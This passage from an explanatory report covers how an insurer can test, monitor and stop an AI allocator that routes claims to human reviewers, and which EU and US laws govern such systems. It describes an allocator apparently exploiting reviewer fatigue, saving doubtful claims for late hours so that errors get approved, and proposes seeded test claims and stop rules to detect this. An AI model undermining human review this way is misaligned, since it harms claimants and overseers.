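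Airports often use TIP to judge individuals. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes using it to evaluate officers' performance, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. An insurer testing an allocator should not judge individual reviewers this way. If the allocator sends a reviewer doubtful claims at the end of a long shift, disciplining her for missing them punishes her for the allocator's scheduling. Judging reviewers on seeds also gives them a reason to learn what seeds look like instead of checking claims.

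Individual results are also imprecise. Buser and colleagues estimate that screeners needed an average of 125 projections each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. When results have consequences for a person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. If the insurer's reviewers differ from one another as much as the screeners did, one reviewer would need about five months to get through 481 seeds. The insurer should report results by team and time of day. If it suspects that someone needs training, it should assess that person separately, when they are rested.

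Testing also adds work. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, participants took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target when extra targets were common, and 13.5 seconds otherwise. The insurer should count seeds as part of the 150 claims a day and expect slower decisions on the rest. It should also reveal a seed as soon as the reviewer rejects it, before she spends ten minutes writing to an invented claimant. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind only when they don't harm the operator's performance or affect the people whose cases are under review.

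### When to stop an allocator, and who decides

No standard gives the insurer a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is truly effective. The insurer should therefore write down its own limits before release, when nobody yet depends on the allocator's output. It should stop the allocator if:

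- its live score would rise with a more tired or deferential reviewer
- it sends doubtful claims to weak hours or weak reviewers more often than a shuffle of the waiting claims would
- the catch rate in any team, part of the day or kind of claim falls below the agreed limit
- claims closed and missed errors per 100 claims rise together after an update
- it exceeds a limit on hours or pace, or treats seeds differently from other claims
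- the insurer can no longer measure the catch rate, for example because the seeding has failed

A limit on the catch rate has to allow for chance. Suppose the normal rate is 80 per cent and the insurer checks 50 late-session seeds each week. If it stops the allocator after any week with 17 or more misses, it will do so by mistake about once in 70 weeks. It will have about a five in six chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent in the first week, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent. Stopping at fewer misses would detect declines sooner but cause more unnecessary stops.

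If the insurer stops the allocator, it should not let the AI system approve claims alone. It needs enough staff to run a fallback, such as giving reviewers claims in random order, with short hours and a slower pace. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, suggests manual review when automated decisions fall below acceptable levels. The insurer should also recheck claims approved since the last satisfactory test.

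The operations manager, who has targets for closing claims, shouldn't be the only person able to stop the allocator. A risk or quality manager without such targets should have that power, and should also approve any restart once someone has found the cause of the problem. Reviewers need to be able to pause the system themselves, because they may notice a bad queue days before it shows in the weekly figures. The EDPS checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says operators must be able to use it without reprisal. An outside body can also hold the power. The aviation authorities allowed the trial of hour-long screening sessions only on condition that the researchers monitored detection regularly and stopped at once if security was at risk.

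## Legal duties on those who allocate work by AI

Suppose the insurer opens an office in Dublin, where EU law applies. Its allocator estimates each reviewer's fatigue from her work log and a heart-rate wristband, then uses the estimate to decide when she gets doubtful claims. As of December 2026, EU law restricts what the insurer may infer about her and how long she may work. The main rules for AI systems that manage workers start in December 2027, and none of them sets a minimum catch rate.

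### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Point 4 of Annex III covers worker management, including systems meant "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples, such as software that assigns shifts and rest periods based partly on punctuality and ratings, or assigns a law firm's cases based on associates' billing hours and turnaround times. A tool that only allocates desks is not high-risk.

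The Act almost certainly treats the insurer's allocator as high-risk, because the allocator estimates a reviewer's fatigue from her own behaviour. The Act exempts some listed systems that do narrow, low-risk jobs, but not if they profile people. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour, which fairly describes building a personal fatigue curve.

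This test depends on the data an allocator uses, not on its objective. An allocator that holds everyone's doubtful claims until 5 p.m. because approvals rise then doesn't use any individual's behaviour, so it may escape the listing. An allocator that uses a reviewer's own record is listed even if it does so to protect her. An operations manager who tunes the queue by hand may be outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people.

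The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A private company's system in use before then is exempt until its design changes significantly. An insurer could therefore launch its allocator in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. Monthly retraining could rearrange a reviewer's whole day, but it is unclear whether it would count as a significant change.

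Once the rules apply, they divide duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds an allocator for its own use is both. As provider, it must assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system keeps learning, the insurer must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as happens when it trains the system on a tired reviewer's approvals.

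Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this is a weak safeguard because training and instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, design and context, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Article 14 does not mention fatigue, pace or session length.

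Article 26 covers deployers. The insurer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk
- keep its logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it

These duties concern oversight of the allocator, not the reviewer's oversight of claims. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the routine settlement of small claims, so the AI system she checks may not be high-risk. If it is not, the Act would require someone to oversee the allocator but would not require her own checks to be effective.

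Companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy for any AI system, although since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Fatigue, emotion and manipulation

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions. The law firm CMS cites the Commission's example of a system that detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents. According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), detecting burnout or depression at work remains banned because the Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly.

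The insurer may therefore use heart rate to estimate that a reviewer is tired, but not that she is angry or frustrated. Heart rate can rise with either, so the builder needs to check what the estimate measures. An estimate based only on hours worked and cases handled avoids this problem because it uses no biometric data. Data protection law still applies to both kinds of estimate, and heart readings may count as health data, which needs a stronger justification. The reviewer's consent is a poor justification because she may not feel free to refuse her employer.

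The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies to those that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Ordinary tiredness is not on that list. The ban might protect a reviewer whose sleep disorder amounts to a disability, or a delivery rider too poor to log off, but only if the allocation system distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

The ban on manipulation is broader. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that:

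- appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision
- lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made
- cause significant harm to her or someone else, or are reasonably likely to

An allocator that saves doubtful claims for late afternoon meets part of this description, because the reviewer approves refusals she would have stopped in the morning and claimants lose money. But it uses her tiredness without causing it, the effect may be unplanned, and losing £500 to a wrong refusal may not be significant harm. The case would be stronger against an allocator that cancelled breaks so that reviewers would approve more refusals of urgent medical care. It would be stronger still if the company had found the pattern in its own tests and kept it, because the technique would be harder to call accidental.

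### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers, such as food-delivery apps. It would not cover the Dublin office's own staff, but if the insurer sent its claims to a crowdwork platform, which splits jobs among many people online, the Directive would cover the platform.

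Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or to infer their state of health, and makes no exception for fatigue. The AI Act classes fatigue as a "physical state", but that may not help a platform, because a physical state could count as a state of health. The vigilance decrement looks psychological. A platform that estimates either from workers' behaviour is taking a legal risk, even if it means to protect them. It can limit their hours without inferring anything about them. Article 7 also forbids collecting data while workers are neither working nor offering to work, which rules out tracking their sleep at home.

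Other articles require a platform to tell workers the main parameters its system uses and their relative importance. This would reveal that fatigue affects the queue, but the text does not expressly require the platform to disclose the score that the system maximises. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision the system makes or supports, including which tasks she gets. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or terminate her account. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee the system, let them override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

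Article 12 comes closest to banning exploitation. A platform may not use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or endangers their health. The Directive's introduction mentions raising the pace and minimising gaps in workflow as ways algorithms intensify work, and Uber's forward dispatch minimised such gaps. But Article 12 protects only people with an employment relationship. The Directive makes that relationship easier to establish by presuming that a worker is an employee where the facts show that the platform directs and controls her.

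Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that four of the 27 had done so. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A directive binds private companies only through national law, so workers in the other 23 states generally can't yet enforce these rights against a platform unless national law already provides them.

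### State laws in the United States

The US has sector rules, such as the fatigue thresholds for passenger railways, and a growing number of state laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied to health insurers and health plans since January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

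The law sets no minimum time per case, but it specifies what the professional must consider, which gives inspectors something to check. It appears to rule out signing batches of denials without opening patients' files, as ProPublica reported Cigna's doctors did. It does not stop an insurer from sending a doctor her hardest files in the tenth hour of a shift.

California has also regulated warehouse quotas since 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Large warehouse employers in California must give workers a written description of each quota, and may not set one that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Workers can ask for their own speed records. These laws address the pace of work more directly than most laws do, but they set no maximum speed. A quota that leaves time for every break could still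 cause back injuries, which were the issue in Amazon's internal studies. The laws also don't cover office work, such as reviewing claims.

Two newer sets of rules apply to offices. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in certain employment decisions, and has banned uses that discriminate. An employer could break that law by using a fatigue model that moves the best work away from older reviewers. California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply to larger businesses and cover the assignment of work to employees. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using a system that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and must explain its logic on request. A person's involvement counts only if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

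### The rules applied to one allocator

The table shows how EU law treats the allocator's possible choices. The last column applies only in member states that have transposed the Directive.

| What the allocator does | Reviewer on the insurer's staff | Reviewer working through a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates fatigue from her work log | Allowed, subject to data protection law | Doubtful, because it may infer health or psychological state |
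| Estimates fatigue from her heart rate | Not banned as emotion recognition, but may need the stronger justification for health data | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Infers anger or frustration from her heart rate | Forbidden, apart from narrow medical and safety exceptions | Forbidden |
| Tracks her sleep at home | Hard to justify under data protection law | Forbidden |
| Lengthens sessions or cuts breaks | Limited by working-time and safety law | Also forbidden if it puts undue pressure on her and she counts as an employee |
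| Saves doubtful claims for when she is tired | No specific rule | No specific rule, unless it creates undue pressure |
| Runs without any measure of her catch rate | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Many of the duties in the middle column come from older laws. Employers must assess risks to health and safety, which would include risks created by an allocator. The EU's Working Time Directive of 2003 generally guarantees 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and a break when the working day exceeds six hours. It also sets a general principle that employers who organise work in a set pattern should adapt it to the worker, particularly to relieve monotony and work at a predetermined rate. A review queue fits that description well, but the principle gives the insurer no numerical limit to follow.

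The sixth row shows the clearest gap. An allocator can move doubtful claims from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. without lengthening the reviewer's day or speeding up her work, so labour law offers little basis for objecting. The harm falls on claimants, who can challenge a wrong refusal but are unlikely to learn what time their claim was reviewed. After December 2027, the insurer's duty to assess the allocator's risks might cover this practice, but only if the harm to claimants counts as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

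### Token approval and responsibility

Critics of mandatory human review argue that it invites token approval. The cheapest way for a company to comply is to hire someone to click "approve", and the experiments on deference suggest that a reviewer may miss most errors even if the company sincerely wants them caught. The requirement can also do harm, because customers may trust a decision more when a person has signed it, and the reviewer is on record as having approved it if it turns out to be wrong.

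The argument for a human-review rule is that it assigns responsibility. An identifiable person must have the authority to overrule the system, and the company must be able to show that the person had it. In the Cigna case, the plans promised that a medical director would decide, which gave patients a legal argument they would not have had against an automated process without such a promise. Regulators also do not have to accept a signature as proof of human review. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a ride-hailing app that sets drivers' pay under formal human oversight, although in practice the algorithm decides and appeals rarely change the result.

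The reply is convincing only where the law holds the company responsible for the conditions of review. Article 26 partly does this by requiring that reviewers have competence, authority and support, and the Platform Work Directive does it more clearly by requiring enough staff. Neither specifies how much time a reviewer needs or how many errors she should catch. California's list of what a doctor must consider is easier to enforce because a log can show whether the doctor opened the file, though not whether she was alert enough to understand it.

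A duty to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch would answer much of the critics' objection, because a company could no longer present a reviewer who catches one error in ten as effective oversight. The insurer can measure this without waiting for a law, by planting errors in the work under review. Its records would also help a reviewer who is blamed for missing an error to show what the allocator had sent her and when.
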